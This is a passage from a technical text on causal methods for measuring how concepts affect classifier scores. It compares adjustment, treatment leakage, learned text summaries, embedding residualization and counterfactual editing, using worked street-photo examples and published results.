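Holding only a summary of the photo fixed can avoid the overlap problem and still give a wrong answer. Suppose cars and bicycles are unrelated, with 250 photos of each combination, so the naive difference of 0.20 is correct. A captioning program counts the vehicles in each photo, and an analyst compares only photos with the caption "one vehicle". Of these, 250 show a car and score 0.3, and 250 show a bicycle and score 0.7. Overlap holds because half of these photos have a car, but the difference is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 instead of 0.20.

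The sign is wrong because, with the number of vehicles fixed at one, a photo can gain a car only by losing its bicycle. The caption is a collider, since both the car and the bicycle affect it. *Adjustments and their Consequences* (Greenland and Pearl, 2010) covers this kind of problem in general, with graphical rules for detecting when adjusting for a third variable changes the association between two others.

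Using all the captions doesn't solve the problem. With an accurate program, no photo captioned "no vehicle" has a car and every photo captioned "two vehicles" has one, so we can't compare photos with and without cars in either group. Suppose instead that the program gives the right count 80% of the time and each of the two wrong counts 10% of the time. Every caption then covers both kinds of photo, so overlap holds, but the adjustment formula gives about 0.12 instead of 0.20.

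Analysts often summarise an input with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from it. If the embedding comes from the last layer of the classifier under study, it determines the score, so holding it fixed has the same result as holding the photo fixed. For example, if a car and a bicycle each added 0.6 to a base score of 0.1, photos with only a car and photos with only a bicycle would both score 0.7. If the last layer recorded only this total, both kinds of photo would have the same embedding, and comparing them would give an effect of 0 instead of 0.6. Matching each input to the one with the nearest embedding reduces the problem because the match is only approximate, but the estimated effect still shrinks towards 0 as the collection grows and the matches get closer.

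Embeddings from other networks usually have the opposite problem, because they predict T too well. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) had language models write texts with more or less of a chosen feature. The texts' embeddings predicted almost perfectly which ones had a lot of the feature. Feldman and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a richer embedding leaves no variation in the treatment to study, while a weaker one misses confounders.

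Neubrander and colleagues prove a limit on how much overlap can remain. Let R be the lowest error rate with which any classifier could predict T from the embedding. Then the share of inputs with a propensity score between α and 1 − α is at most R / α. For each of these inputs, even the best guess about T is wrong with probability at least α, so if they make up a share s of all inputs, they add at least α × s to R. If the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time when it predicts from the embedding whether a photo shows a car, at most 0.01 / 0.1 = 10% of photos have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

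The problem was even worse in their simulations, in which certain words defined the treatment. They summarised each document by how much of it was about each topic, and two of the topics consisted of treatment words. On average over 1,000 simulations, 99.98% of documents had estimated propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. The true effect was 0.5, and the naive difference was off by 0.110 on average. Weighting by these propensity scores reduced the error only to 0.090. A regression on the same topics reduced it to 0.019, perhaps because the simulated outcomes were simple sums, which a regression can extrapolate to combinations that never occur.

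### Treatment leakage

Social scientists have studied a milder version of this problem, in which the treatment is outside the text but the text reveals it. Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022), in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, call this treatment leakage. It occurs when the text depends on the treatment even among cases with the same value of the confounder. For example, a policy document may describe both a country's political situation, which is a confounder, and the programme whose effect a researcher wants to measure.

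They tested the consequences on documents generated by GPT-2, an early language model. The treatment, whose true effect was 5, influenced some paragraphs, and a hidden confounder influenced others.

| What the analysis adjusted for, besides the observed confounders | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.3 |
| The whole text | −7.0 |
| The text without the paragraphs that the treatment influenced | 3.5 |
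| The hidden confounder itself | 5.5 |

Using the whole text was worse than ignoring it. The analysis weighted each case by 1 divided by the estimated probability of the treatment it had received. Because the text revealed the treatment, nearly all these probabilities, and therefore the weights, were close to 1. The weighting thus removed almost no bias, probably not even the bias from the observed confounders. These figures come from a single simulation with deliberately chosen settings, so they show that this problem can occur but not how large it typically is.

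Using only text written before the treatment does not always prevent leakage. Statisticians usually decide whether to adjust for a variable by whether it precedes the treatment. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017) quote Rosenbaum as writing in 2002 that there is "little or no reason" to avoid adjusting for a variable that describes subjects before treatment. Daoud, Johansson and Jerzak (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Treatment Leakage in Text-Based Causal Inference*, give a counterexample. On 1 January, a doctor writes in a patient's journal that she will give a certain treatment because of the patient's condition, and she gives it on 2 January. The entry reveals the treatment as clearly as one written on 3 January would. They regard this as a paradox, but it largely disappears if the treatment is taken to begin with the doctor's decision, which she made before writing the entry.

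Random assignment doesn't prevent leakage either. Feng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation*, study discounts at the online retailer JD.com. Randomising a discount makes it unrelated to anything recorded before it was assigned, but if a seller then adds "clearance" to the product's description, the description depends on the discount. They propose a way to make a model rely less on such clues to the treatment, but note that it does not make post-treatment text a valid covariate.

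In an audit of a classifier, the treatment is part of the input, so leakage is as strong as it can be. If photos were chosen at random to get a car, the naive difference would be correct apart from chance and would need no adjustment. Holding the finished photos fixed would then ruin the comparison.

### Concept labels read from the input

This argument doesn't rule out ordinary adjustment for a label that would stay the same if T changed. The bicycle labels in the street photos can meet this condition, even though people or programs produced them by looking at the photos, and a photo is a post-treatment variable. Adding a car to a scene changes the pixels, the embedding and perhaps the caption, but not whether the scene contains a bicycle, so a bicycle label that is always correct doesn't change either.

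Label errors matter in two ways. Suppose one program misses 20% of all bicycles, while another misses 40% of bicycles in photos with a car and none in photos without one. The bicycle classifier still detects the bicycles that these programs miss, and neither program reports bicycles that aren't there. The true effect of a car is 0.20, and the table gives the estimated effect in two collections of 1,000 photos.

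| Bicycle labels used for adjustment | Cars and bicycles unrelated | Cars and bicycles mostly together |
|---|---|---|
| None (naive difference) | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Correct labels | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20% of bicycles missed everywhere | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 40% of bicycles missed in photos with a car | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Errors in the bicycle labels that are unrelated to cars leave some of the confounding in place, because some photos labelled "no bicycle" still contain bicycles, and more of these photos also contain cars. Daoud and colleagues likewise warn that when a language model extracts a confounder from text, estimates based on the noisy values are likely to be biased and need correction.

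Errors that depend on cars can also create bias where there was none. In the collection where cars and bicycles are unrelated, both programs miss 100 of the 500 bicycles, but only the second gives a wrong estimate. All of its missed bicycles are in photos with cars, so among photos labelled "no bicycle", they raise the scores of only those with cars.

The last row also illustrates a much older result from statistics. Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable That Has Been Affected by the Treatment*, asks whether adjusting for a variable that the treatment affected can help when a pre-treatment variable is missing. He concludes that no single policy suits all observational studies, because estimates can be biased with or without the adjustment. The flawed bicycle labels reduce the error from 0.36 to 0.24 when cars and bicycles mostly occur together, but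 increase it from 0 to 0.10 when they are unrelated.

An analyst can find out which kind of error a program makes by having people carefully label a sample of photos and comparing the program's error rates on photos with and without a car. With text, the people labeling may themselves make errors that depend on T. Someone who has just read about a rude waiter might take an ambiguous remark about the food as a complaint, so the food label would partly measure the service.

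Even an accurate label can depend on T if it records only what is visible. If a parked car completely hides a bicycle, adding the car changes the label "visible bicycle" from 1 to 0. That label is a mediator, and holding it fixed removes the part of the car's effect that comes from hiding bicycles. To include this part, the analyst needs to know whether the car hides a bicycle, which the photo can't show.

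## Can part of the input be held fixed instead?

A correct bicycle label is a summary of the photo. It keeps the one fact that confounds the comparison and leaves out everything that only reveals the car, so holding the label fixed works even though holding the whole photo fixed does not. But an analyst may not have such labels, or may not know which concepts confound the comparison, so several research groups have tried to learn a suitable summary from the inputs.

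A good summary predicts T as well as the confounders do, and no better. Someone who knows only whether a street photo shows a bicycle can guess whether it shows a car with an error rate of 20% at best. Neubrander and colleagues compare summaries against this lowest possible error rate. If a summary can predict cars with only 1% error, it contains more information about cars than the bicycles can account for, which reduces overlap. A summary that can't do better than 50% has lost the information about bicycles. In practice, nobody knows the right error rate, because nobody has measured the confounders.

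Even a summary with the right error rate can fail to remove the confounding. For example, the summary could be a faulty car detector that is wrong on a random 20% of photos. It predicts cars as well as the bicycle label does, and overlap holds. But holding it fixed gives 0.56, the same as the naive difference, because the detector's errors are unrelated to bicycles.

### Splitting a text into parts

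Gui and Veitch imagine dividing a text into three parts. The first depends only on the target concept, the second only on other properties, and the third on both. If the concept is politeness and the text is an email asking for a refund, "please" and "thank you" might belong to the first part and the order number to the second. The description of the fault might belong to the third, since it depends on both the product and how polite the writer is.

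Gui and Veitch propose holding fixed the two parts that other properties influence and ignoring the part that depends only on T. If the ignored part contains enough clues to T, the rest no longer determines T and overlap returns. This gives a direct effect, because the description of the fault is a mediator and is held fixed. They average this effect over the texts that have T, not all texts.

Their theorem makes three assumptions:

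- **Causal structure.** The text contains every common cause of T and the reader's response, and the part that depends only on T affects the response only by making the reader perceive T.
- **Overlap.** Both values of T can occur with any content of the two parts held fixed.
- **Intention equals perception.** Readers perceive the tone that the writer intended.

The method doesn't require marking these parts in a real email, which nobody can do. Let Q(t, X) be the expected response to text X when the concept has the value t. Under the first assumption, Q depends only on t and the two parts held fixed. The pair (Q(0, X), Q(1, X)) therefore leaves out the part that depends only on T. Gui and Veitch prove that holding this pair fixed is enough to obtain the direct effect.

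In the street photos, with the score as the response, the pair is (0.7, 0.9) for every photo with a bicycle and (0.1, 0.3) for every photo without one. Grouping the photos by this pair therefore gives the same two groups as a bicycle label would, without anyone having labelled bicycles. Cars appear in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, so overlap holds, and the difference within each group is 0.20.

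### Estimating the two numbers

The difficulty is that each text shows the response for only one value of T. Gui and Veitch estimate the pair, and then the effect, in four steps:

1. They train DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with separate outputs for the responses to texts with and without T. A third output predicts T, which should keep the network from discarding confounders.
2. They divide the texts into five groups and make the predictions for each group with a network trained on the other four.
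3. They estimate each text's propensity score from the two predicted responses alone.
4. They combine the predictions and propensity scores in this formula:

**Effect** = (1 / n₁) × [sum over texts with T of (Y − Q₀) − sum over texts without T of (Y − Q₀) × p / (1 − p)]

Here Y is the actual response, Q₀ is the predicted response without T, p is the propensity score and n₁ is the number of texts with T. For each text with T, the first sum compares the actual response with the predicted response without T. The second sum corrects errors in those predictions using texts whose response without T is known, giving more weight to those that resemble texts with T.

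After the correction, the remaining error depends on the error in the predicted responses multiplied by the error in the propensity scores, so two moderately accurate models can together give an accurate estimate.

Gui and Veitch tested this on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music, comparing five-star reviews with one- and two-star reviews. They simulated a response that depended on the rating, whether the product was a CD, and random noise. The true effect of the rating was either 1 or 0. The table gives the range over eight settings.

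| Method | Average bias | 95% intervals that contained the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Naive difference | 1.07 to 2.15 | Not reported |
| Predicted responses only | 0.08 to 0.56 | 0% to 2% |
| Full method | 0.00 to 0.11 | 57% to 87% |

The bias formula explains the first row. Whether the product was a CD changed the response by 10 or 20, depending on the setting. A bias of 1.07 or 2.14 therefore means the share of CDs differed by only about 11 percentage points between the two groups of reviews. If the confounder is strong enough, a small difference in its frequency can cause a bias larger than the effect being measured.

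The full method removed most of this bias, but its intervals were too narrow. Its accuracy also depended on which model was used to estimate the propensity scores. Of the five models tested, logistic regression and one type of Gaussian process worked well, but the other three had biases of up to 0.53, and at most 41% of their intervals contained the true effect. Analysts working with real data don't know the true effect, so they can't use it to check which model to trust.

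### Should the summary learn to predict the target concept?

Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, object to the third output of Gui and Veitch's network, which trains the summary to predict T from the text. The summary can then become a perfect predictor of T, which violates overlap. Gui and Veitch try to avoid this by estimating propensity scores only from the two predicted responses, but these come from the same network and can still contain information about T.

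This happened when Neubrander and colleagues tested the method on other Amazon reviews, with positive or negative wording as the treatment. Typically only 2% to 6% of the reviews had estimated propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. When confounding was weak, a version that capped extreme scores had a bias of 0.169 for a yes-or-no response, slightly more than the naive difference (0.151), but a bias of 0.142 for a numerical response, much less than the naive difference (0.606).

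In Imai and Nakamura's own method, a language model, Llama 3, writes each text or repeats an existing one. The model represents the end of the text with 4,096 numbers, and they train a network to compress these into a summary that predicts the response. Like Gui and Veitch's network, theirs has separate outputs for texts with and without T, but it isn't trained to predict T. They estimate propensity scores from the summary only after it is finished.

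Neubrander and colleagues blame TextCause's failure on the lack of such training and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They keep the prediction task but first hide the words that define T.

Imai and Nakamura's central assumption, separability, is that the response depends on T and a set of other features, and that a writer could change T without changing those features. In their toy examples, replacing "He" with "She" in "He is a lawyer" changes the pronoun but not the profession, so pronoun and profession are separable. Replacing "Mrs." with "Mr." in "Mrs. Park loves her children" also requires changing "her" to "his", so title and pronoun are not separable. In a photo, a car that hides a bicycle would violate separability if visible bicycles affect the score.

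Separability is stricter than Gui and Veitch's assumptions, which allow part of the text to depend on both T and other properties. But it removes the need to choose between direct and total effects, because none of the features held fixed can be a mediator.

To test both methods, Imai and Nakamura had Llama 3 write 4,000 biographies of invented politicians and simulated how people would rate them. In one version, the treatment was a mention of military service, which could be separated from the confounders. In the other, the treatment and a confounder were topics that shared words such as "college" and "senator". The true effect was between 10 and 20 points. The table gives the bias of each method. For Imai and Nakamura's method, the figures are for newly written texts.

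| Version and strength of confounding | Naive difference | Gui and Veitch | Imai and Nakamura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable, weak | 3.6 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Separable, moderate | 8.0 | 2.1 | −1.1 |
| Separable, strong | 86 | 208 | −15 |
| Not separable, weak | 2.2 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Not separable, moderate | 4.4 | 12.1 | 6.7 |
| Not separable, strong | 44 | 207 | 76 |

When separability held, Imai and Nakamura's method had the smallest bias, although with strong confounding the bias was about as large as the effect. When separability failed, both methods did worse than the naive difference, and many estimated propensity scores were close to 0, which Imai and Nakamura recommend treating as a warning sign.

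The methods can also give very different estimates on real data. In a survey experiment, voters rated real politicians' biographies from 0 to 100. Imai and Nakamura's method estimated that a military background adds 4.9 points, while Gui and Veitch's gave 45.7. The true effect is unknown, but 45.7 points is implausible. Every propensity score used to compute it was below 0.01 or above 0.99.

### Removing the target concept from an embedding

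Instead of learning a new summary, an analyst could remove the information about T from an ordinary embedding. Feldman and colleagues did this for texts from language models. They took 300 texts each from council meeting comments, political advertisements and Reddit posts. Three language models wrote replies while the researchers turned up one internal feature of the model, such as "insults", in 25 steps. With nine features per model and collection, this produced 607,500 replies. The treatment was whether the feature's strength in the finished reply was in the top or bottom fifth.

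Turning up one feature in a model also changes other aspects of its output. One model's reply to a speaker at a council meeting originally supported a ban on leaf blowers. With "insults" turned up, the reply attacked the speaker and no longer supported the ban. If insults and opinions both affect readers, the analyst needs to hold the opinion fixed to measure the effect of the insults. Holding the full embedding fixed doesn't solve this, because the embedding also reveals the insults.

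Feldman and colleagues propose two ways to remove information about T, which they call residualization:

- **Column by column.** For each number in the embedding, predict its value from T and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted values.
- **Dropping the first principal component.** Rotate the embedding so that its first number measures the direction in which the texts differ most, then delete that number. In their data, most of the removable information about T was in this direction.

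They also prove a limit on the bias that remains after holding a summary fixed, provided overlap holds:

**Bias** ≤ 2 × L × δ

Here δ is the largest remaining difference, over all values of the summary, between the other features of texts with T and those of texts without it. The difference at each value is the average distance that one group's features would have to shift to match the other's. L is the most that the expected response can change per unit of that distance.

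For the street photos with nothing held fixed, δ is the gap of 0.6 in how often bicycles appear, and L is the 0.6 that a bicycle adds to the score. This makes the limit 0.72, but the actual bias is 0.36. Feldman and colleagues' proof in fact gives the tighter limit L × δ, which is 0.36 here. An analyst usually can't calculate either limit, because that requires measuring the features that the summary may have missed.

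In the simulations, the true average effect was 5. For features that responded reasonably well to steering, the average bias for each language model was 3.9 to 4.3 when the analysis held the full embedding fixed. Residualizing column by column reduced the bias to 1.2 to 1.6, and dropping the first component reduced it to 1.0 to 1.2. For features that responded poorly, the column-by-column method sometimes failed completely, with an average bias of 379 for one model.

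The design of this test favours residualization. Feldman and colleagues calculated the simulated responses from T and the residualized embeddings, so the method held fixed the same numbers that had produced the responses. Those numbers also could not cause much confounding, because subtracting what T predicts from a column gives it about the same average in texts with and without T. If the response is a weighted sum of such columns, the naive difference should also be close to 5, but the researchers did not report it. Their results are good evidence that holding a full embedding fixed does harm, but not that residualization removes confounding.

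This can fail with the street photos. Suppose the embedding is two numbers, one for the car and one for the bicycle, each 1 or 0. An analyst then estimates the car's effect by regressing the score on T and what remains of the embedding.

| What the regression holds fixed | Estimated effect of a car |
|---|---|
| Nothing (naive difference) | 0.56 |
| The bicycle number | 0.20 |
| The embedding, residualized column by column | 0.56 |
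| The embedding without its first principal component | 0.80 |

Residualizing column by column sets the car number to 0 for every photo, as intended. But it also subtracts 0.8 from the bicycle number in photos with a car and 0.2 in the rest, which removes the difference between the two groups in how often bicycles appear. That difference is the confounding the analyst wanted to correct, so the estimate goes back to 0.56.

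Dropping the first component is even worse here. Cars and bicycles mostly occur together, so the photos differ most in the sum of the two numbers. Dropping that sum leaves the car number minus the bicycle number, which is 0 for photos with both vehicles and for photos with neither. Comparing those photos gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80.

Feldman and colleagues' texts were less vulnerable to this problem because every original text had to have replies in both groups. The problem matters more for inputs that an auditor merely collects. Neubrander and colleagues found it when they applied LEACE, a method that erases everything a linear model could use to predict T, to their simulated documents. The average bias was exactly the same as that of the naive difference. As they point out, confounders predict T by definition, so erasing everything that predicts T also erases the confounders.

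### Hiding the words that define the target concept

Neubrander and colleagues instead remove the words that define T before computing the summary. "I loved this book" and "I hated this movie" then differ only in the product, which may be a confounder. Neubrander and colleagues prove that overlap is as good as the confounders allow if the remaining words are unrelated to T among texts with the same confounders.

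In their simulated documents, this reduced the bias from 0.110 to about 0.009, and the share of documents with extreme propensity scores from nearly 100% to 1.7%. With Amazon reviews and a yes-or-no response, the bias was 0.029 when confounding was weak and 0.100 when it was strong. Both were less than half the bias of the naive difference.

Hiding words requires a list of the words that define the concept, which is easier to write for positive wording than for politeness. The gaps can also reveal T. If every text with T has one hidden word and the other texts have none, the gap is as informative about T as the original word. For the reviews, Neubrander and colleagues therefore trained the network on texts with hidden words but computed the final summaries from the full texts.

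Changing the question can also make overlap hold automatically. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, score each text by how strongly it shows a feature, keeping every score away from 0 and 1. They then compare the average response when high-scoring texts become more common with the average when low-scoring texts do.

If street photos with a car have a feature score of 0.9 and the others 0.1, the average bicycle score is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.724 with the feature "on" and 0.276 with it "off". The difference, about 0.45, is smaller than the naive difference but still includes the effect of bicycles, so it shows what kind of photo scores higher, not the effect of cars alone. Separating the effect of cars from that of bicycles requires holding the rest of the scene fixed, as Wibisono and Wang do with the content of a text when they look for changes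 in style that a writer could make.

### When the response is a classifier score

These methods were designed for responses such as readers' ratings, and the experiments above do not test them on classifier scores. We can therefore only infer from their assumptions what carries over to a classifier.

A classifier score has no noise, but the guarantees for both Gui and Veitch's and Imai and Nakamura's confidence intervals require responses to vary around their predicted values. A network can in principle predict f(X) without error, so the guarantees don't apply. Adding random noise to the scores would satisfy the condition, but the analyst would learn nothing new about the classifier.

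The more serious problem is that Q(0, X) is never observed for a photo with a car. It is the score the same scene would get without the car, and a network can learn it only from photos without cars. A rule that gives 0.1, plus 0.6 for a bicycle, fits those photos perfectly and leads to the correct effect of 0.20. But the classifier itself fits them equally well and leads to an effect of 0. Only the assumption that Q(0, X) does not depend on the car rules out the classifier, and training does not enforce that assumption.

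Imai and Nakamura's summary has the same weakness. The classifier score is a one-number summary that predicts the score perfectly, and holding the score fixed gives an effect of 0 wherever a comparison is possible. In the street photos, a check for overlap would reveal the mistake, because scores of 0.9 and 0.3 occur only with a car and scores of 0.7 and 0.1 only without one.

Readers' responses also leave one of the two values unobserved, but the assumed structure is more plausible there. A reader may react to an email's politeness whichever polite words the writer chose, while a classifier's score may depend on details of the car. Suppose a small car adds 0.1 to the score and a large one adds 0.3, and both are equally common in every kind of scene. The average effect of a car is still 0.20, and holding the bicycle fixed still gives it. But a network given the whole photo can predict the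 score better by learning the car's size. Its summary then contains a fact that exists only for photos with cars, so it reveals T again.

Hiding the concept before computing the summary carries over best. If a list of words defines the concept, an analyst can run the classifier on the full texts, compute summaries from the same texts with those words removed, and compare texts with similar summaries. The summary can no longer simply reproduce the score, because it lacks words that the classifier used. The analyst still has to assume that the remaining words contain the confounders and reveal nothing else about T.

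Covering the car in a photo with a grey rectangle would reveal that a car had been there, so the analyst would have to fill the gap with a plausible piece of street. But an analyst who can do that convincingly can run the classifier on the edited photo and measure the missing score instead of predicting it.

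## Does editing the input avoid the problem?

If an edit removes the car from a photo and changes nothing else, the analyst can compare scores for the same scene with and without the car. The bicycle, the light, the camera and every unlabelled concept are the same in both versions, so they can't explain a difference in score and there is nothing to adjust for. In the causal model, the edit turns g(1, B, N) into g(0, B, N), which is the intervention that defines the concept effect.

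A perfect editor would remove the car from 500 street photos and add one to the other 500. Every score would change by 0.20, even though bicycles are much more common in the photos with cars. Editing also doesn't require overlap. If every bicycle in the collection stood next to a car, the editor would create the missing photos of a bicycle alone. The analyst should still edit in both directions, because removing cars gives the average effect in photos with cars, adding them gives the average effect in photos without them, and the two can differ.

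### When the editor changes more than the target

Suppose that removing the car also removes the bicycle in 25% of edits to photos that show both. The score then falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in those edits and from 0.9 to 0.7 in the rest, so the average drop is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35 instead of 0.20. The error is the bicycle's effect times the share of edits that remove the bicycle, 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Editing more photos does not reduce this error, which follows the same bias formula as before, with the editor's side effect in place of the difference between two groups of photos.

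Editors make such mistakes because they learn from data in which the concepts occur together. Bjøru and colleagues edit the CelebA faces with StarGAN, the image generator that Goyal and colleagues used for hair colour. They warn that a generator that can set only age may learn to add grey hair whenever it makes a face older. Training penalises this mix-up if the generator can also set hair colour, so they gave it all the concepts in their explanation at once and checked the results by eye.

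The yes-or-no labels cause a second side effect. StarGAN's only age labels are "young" and "old", so when it adds glasses to a face labelled young, it may also make the face look more like the young faces it was trained on. For someone near the borderline, this shift in age could change the classifier's answer, and the measured effect of glasses would wrongly include that change.

Poor image quality can also affect the measurement. When Bjøru and colleagues added grey hair to images, the prediction changed from young to old with a probability of 0.58 for men and 0.18 for women. They say the grey-haired images looked worse than the others, which may have contributed to these results.

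### Deciding what else may change

When the input is text, the analyst can tell a language model which concepts to leave unchanged as it edits. Gat and colleagues derive these instructions from a causal graph. The prompt names the target concept and its new value, then lists the confounders to hold fixed. To measure a direct effect, it also lists the mediators to hold fixed. For a total effect, it explicitly allows the mediators to change in response.

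Gat and colleagues tried this with the patient whose cough can cause a sore throat. GPT-4 weakened the cough and kept the other symptoms when they asked it to. When they asked for the total effect, one edited message kept the sore throat nearly as it was and another made it milder. In principle, the edits should include both outcomes, because a weaker cough only sometimes means a better throat, but nothing ensures that the language model produces them in the right proportions. In the earlier invented example, removing the cough should reduce the share of patients with a sore throat from 70% to 20%, for a total effect of 0.5. If the edits reduced it only to 45%, the estimate would be 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. Gat and colleagues suggest reweighting the edits to correct this, which requires knowing the right proportions.

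The choice of graph can noticeably change the answer. Bjøru and colleagues considered young women without make-up whom a classifier had rated unattractive. Adding make-up changed the rating with a probability of 0.410 if make-up could also alter how pointed the nose and how arched the eyebrows look, and 0.353 if those features stayed fixed. The second figure is the appropriate one for a reader who doubts that make-up changes the apparent shape of a nose. They built the graph partly from correlations in the data and used a language model to decide which way the arrows pointed. They also treated age and gender as independent, although the two are correlated in CelebA, because they attributed that correlation to how the photos were selected. Such an explanation holds only for the chosen concepts, the graph and its equations.

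### Editing compared with matching

Gat and colleagues tested language models' edits of the CEBaB restaurant reviews, using people's edits as the reference. They explained five classifiers, three small ones and two versions of Llama 2, and averaged the errors over 24 changes, such as changing service from negative to positive. Each method produced either one or ten substitutes for the edited review, and when there were ten, they averaged the scores. The error below averages three measures like those in the earlier CEBaB table, and lower is better.

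| Source of the substitute review | Error with one | Error with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Edit by T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, shown none | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Real review, matched with a specially trained embedding | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Real review with the same predicted values for the other aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
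| Random real review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Real review, matched on the propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Edits were clearly better than matches. T5 had an advantage because it had learned from human edits of the same kind as the reference, but ChatGPT, given no examples, came close without that advantage. The last row fits the earlier argument about overlap. The propensity score here came from the whole text, so it probably measured how plainly a review expresses the target aspect and contained little about the other three aspects.

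The specially trained embedding is a compromise between editing and matching. During training, ChatGPT writes edits of each review, some changing the target aspect and some wrongly changing another. The embedding model learns to place a review close to its correct edits, somewhat less close to real reviews that match it on the other aspects, and further from the wrong edits and unsuitable reviews. Once the model is trained, explaining a classifier requires only a search through real reviews. Explaining 100 examples took 0.27 seconds, compared with 84 seconds for T5 and about 245 for ChatGPT.

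Matching is limited by the reviews available, and an auditor will rarely have a good substitute among them. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the candidates, the method's error fell to 0.09, so it could find a good substitute when there was one.

Editing also beat matching in a second test, on tweets about topics such as abortion and climate change, where the concepts were the writer's age, gender and job. ChatGPT's edits had an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method. But GPT-4 wrote the reference edits, so any side effect that the two related models share would not count as an error. Matching did better in LIBERTy, perhaps because a CEBaB editor only has to leave the other aspects alone, while a LIBERTy editor would have to reproduce everything the target concept influences.

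### What the ranking theorem assumes

Gat and colleagues prove that edits rank concepts correctly, assuming that the score of an edited input equals the score of a perfect edit plus an error that averages zero. These errors cancel over many inputs, so the estimate equals the concept effect. This cancellation also explains why ten edits are better than one.

The second half of the theorem concerns methods that use only the inputs, their scores and the labels of the target concept, such as the naive difference. Every such method ranks two concepts wrongly in some cases. The proof adds a hidden confounder, as in this variant of the street photos. Suppose painted cycle lanes appear in exactly the photos that show a bicycle. One classifier adds 0.6 for a bicycle and ignores the lane. Another adds 0.1 for a bicycle and 0.5 for the lane. Both add 0.2 for a car, so they give every photo in the collection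 the same score. The bicycle has a larger effect than the car on the first classifier's score, but a smaller effect on the second's. A method that works from the observed scores ranks the two concepts the same way for both classifiers, so it must be wrong about one of them.

Erasing only the bicycle would distinguish the two classifiers, because the score would fall by 0.6 for one and 0.1 for the other. But an editor trained on these photos had no examples of a bicycle without a lane, so it may erase the lane too. The score would then fall by 0.6 for both classifiers, and the edits would fail in the same way as the naive difference.

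The hard part is therefore meeting the theorem's assumption. Random editing errors satisfy it, but a tendency to change correlated concepts does not. In the street photos that show both vehicles, the faulty editor's error averages 0.15, so ten edits of each photo would only bring the estimate closer to 0.35. If another concept truly added 0.3 to the score and the editor handled it perfectly, the car would wrongly rank above it.

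### Removing a concept or replacing it

A car is either present or absent, but a concept such as a person's income has a value that an editor can replace or delete, and the two edits can lead to different conclusions. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) use both edits in *Walk the Talk?* to check whether language models' explanations of their answers mention the concepts that influenced those answers.

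One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the question is who is generally incompetent. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always answered that this was undetermined. When an edit removed any mention of the men's wealth, the two GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. When an edit swapped the men's wealth instead, both GPT models were more likely to choose him than with the original question, and GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely. Neither edit changed Claude's answers.

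The removal suggests that any mention of social status made the GPT models less likely to choose, which Matton and colleagues attribute to safety training. The swap shows that the models' answers also depended on which man was rich. An auditor who used only one kind of edit would have missed one of these effects. For questions about patients, however, Matton and colleagues used only removal, because it is hard to tell whether a small change in a clinical measurement should matter.

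Removal can also mislead, because the model may infer the deleted value from what remains. Suppose a job application states the applicant's race and gives a first name that is common only in that group. A classifier subtracts 0.2 from the score if at least one of these clues is present. Deleting either clue alone has an effect of 0 because the other remains, but deleting both raises the score by 0.2. The zeros are correct for the effect of each clue with the other held fixed, but they would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether race affects the score.

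Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and they suggest changing several concepts at once. In this example, doing so would reveal the effect of race, but the measurement would also include any other effects of the name on the score.

### Rewriting twice

Some side effects of editing are unrelated to the target concept. For example, a language model that rewrites a sloppy text tends to tidy it up whatever the instruction was. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting each text twice, first to change the target concept and then to change it back. It compares the two rewrites and ignores the original, so that both texts being compared were rewritten by the language model. In this paper, f is a reward model, which scores the responses of other language models.

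Their clearest test measures the effect of beginning a film review with a vowel, which should be zero. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. In one example, the original began with a vowel, was full of typos and got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, corrected the typos unasked, and the reward rose to −5.6. The second rewrite began with a vowel again, had no typos and also got −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for starting with a vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0. As the researchers increased the share of misspelt words, the naive difference and the single-rewrite estimate both moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

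In a second test, they measured how the length of a review affects a sentiment classifier, using 11 samples of about 9,000 reviews. In the first sample, length was unrelated to sentiment. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one short, so adjusting for sentiment would have been impossible. The naive difference changed greatly from sample to sample, while the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero throughout. This is good evidence that editing can work without overlap. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

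Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions:

- The side effects of a rewrite follow the same distribution whether it adds the target concept or removes it.
- Their influence on the score is simply added to that of everything else, so it does not depend on the target concept.

Correcting typos plausibly meets the first assumption, but changing a correlated concept may not. Take the street photos that show both vehicles, and suppose the faulty editor never puts back a bicycle it has removed. Either both edited versions have the bicycle or neither does, so rewriting twice gives the correct 0.20. But an editor that has learned that cars and bicycles often appear together may also add a bicycle when it adds a car. If it always removed and added them together, the two edited versions would score 0.1 and 0.9, and rewriting twice would give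 0.80, the same as a single edit.

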